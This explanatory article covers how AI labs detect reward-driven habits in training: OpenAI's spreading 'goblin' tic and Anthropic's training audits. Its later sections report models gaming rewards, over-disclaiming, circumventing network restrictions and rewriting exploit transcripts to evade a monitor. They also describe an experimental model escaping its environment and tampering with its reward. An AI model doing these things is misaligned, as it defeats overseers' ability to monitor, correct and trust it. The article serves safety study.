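| November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1 | Users found the model overfamiliar, and a safety researcher had met several goblins | Counted the words in ChatGPT: "goblin" was up 175% and "gremlin" 52%, which didn't seem alarming |
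| Early 2026, with GPT-5.4 | Staff and users saw a larger rise | Traced the habit to a reward and, in mid-March, retired the personality it belonged to |
| Testing of GPT-5.5 | Staff saw the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Added an instruction to suppress it |

The reward belonged to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language, and a reward signal encouraged the model to follow that style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. If they had come from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

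A third of the mentions still came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words over training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.04%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under another.

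Reusing the model's answers as training data could spread the habit. Developers sometimes use answers generated during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. If those examples mention goblins, the next model is more likely to mention goblins too, and its answers may in turn become examples. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

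OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

### How comparing rewards located the cause

OpenAI's researchers used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. For any one reward signal, the comparison amounts to

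$$U = \bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}$$

where the two terms are the average scores of the answers with and without the words. Using answers to the same task keeps its difficulty and subject from distorting the result.

Suppose the policy writes eight explanations of a software fault and four of them mention a gremlin. A correctness reward averages 0.7 on both the answers that mention it and those that don't. A style reward averages 0.8 on the gremlin answers and 0.6 on the others. The uplift $U$ is zero for correctness and 0.2 for style, so the style reward is the one to investigate.

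In OpenAI's audit, the Nerdy reward stood out at once. It favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, while a reward with no preference would favor them in about half. OpenAI doesn't report how strongly the reward favored them. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring creature words in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce at least 16 of 21 only 1.3% of the time.

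The comparison identified the responsible signal, but it doesn't prove that the signal rewarded the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. A team could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in each answer and scoring it again. OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in its account.

### Where the goblins could have been stopped

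Several safeguards would probably have missed this habit. A single mention of a goblin leaves an answer as correct and useful as before, so an audit grader that scores answers one at a time is unlikely to mark it down. The habit would also have barely increased a KL penalty, since raising a word's frequency from 0.01% to 1% of answers adds only about 0.04 nats to the KL divergence.

Random human checks would rarely have turned up an example. If 3 in 10,000 ChatGPT answers mentioned a goblin, a sample of 300 would have a 9% chance of containing one. With GPT-5.4's proportions, 300 Nerdy answers would have a 91% chance. This is a reason to sample separately from each condition that has its own reward. Even then, a reader who saw a single goblin would probably have found it charming and not recognized a problem.

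The team needed to count phrases across thousands of answers. They could have done this during the first training run with the Nerdy reward, and a program could then have calculated the uplift for each phrase that was becoming more common. Someone would still have had to decide which of the playful phrases were unwanted.

OpenAI came close to finding the cause in November 2025, when it measured the rise in creature words after GPT-5.1. The reward comparison that later identified the cause needs only stored answers and their scores. Had researchers run it then, they might have removed the reward before it influenced GPT-5.5's training. They could also have screened model-written answers before using them for fine-tuning. Comparing word frequencies in those answers with those in human-written text should have flagged the creature words, though it would have left the reward in place.

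### What laboratories report about checking their own runs

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic caught while the run was still in progress. During reinforcement learning in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some of its training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes spread to tasks that didn't, much as the goblins spread beyond Nerdy. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers.

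Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits. If that checkpoint was really free of them, they had been present for at most three days of training when Anthropic found them. Anthropic doesn't report how common they had become by then.

In this and the other 2026 accounts of training checks, the companies are reporting on themselves. They choose the tests, the thresholds and the results they publish, and outsiders can't examine the transcripts. The reports do include some failures. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks together with their software and graders) for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than staff could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Human reviewers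 had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic used summarization tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task.

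In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic measured how well its training monitor recognized known exploits. The monitor detected about 90% of the tested exploits often enough to rate them as severe issues. The misses included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it, and some cases where the model did only the graded part of a task. Both resemble the weaknesses of rubric graders, so the 90% figure may overstate how much protection the monitor gives in rubric-based runs.

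Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of exploits to avoid detection. After one attempt, every exploit still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of them below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't use the monitor's verdicts as a reward. Staff act on the findings, but they develop fixes using a separate evaluation and take the new training data from a third source.

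A technical error weakened another part of this protection. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, it gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Rewarding that text could teach a model to hide the signs of exploitation that monitors look for. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic's procedures but credits the company with reporting the problem openly.

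OpenAI also monitors reasoning, and in August 2026 it described frontier reinforcement learning runs as one of the main places where it had concentrated this monitoring. The monitoring may be less reliable for newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, discusses OpenAI's next system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, including its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

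To find out what undetected exploitation can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree, which the company attributes largely to its work on monitoring and reducing exploitation. The experiment concentrated flawed environments in one run, so it doesn't show how much damage a few missed ones would do.

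Outside tests of released models provide some evidence. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that measured how often models pursued a score instead of completing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these tests cover finished models, they can't show whether a low rate came from catching exploits during training or from having few exploitable tasks.
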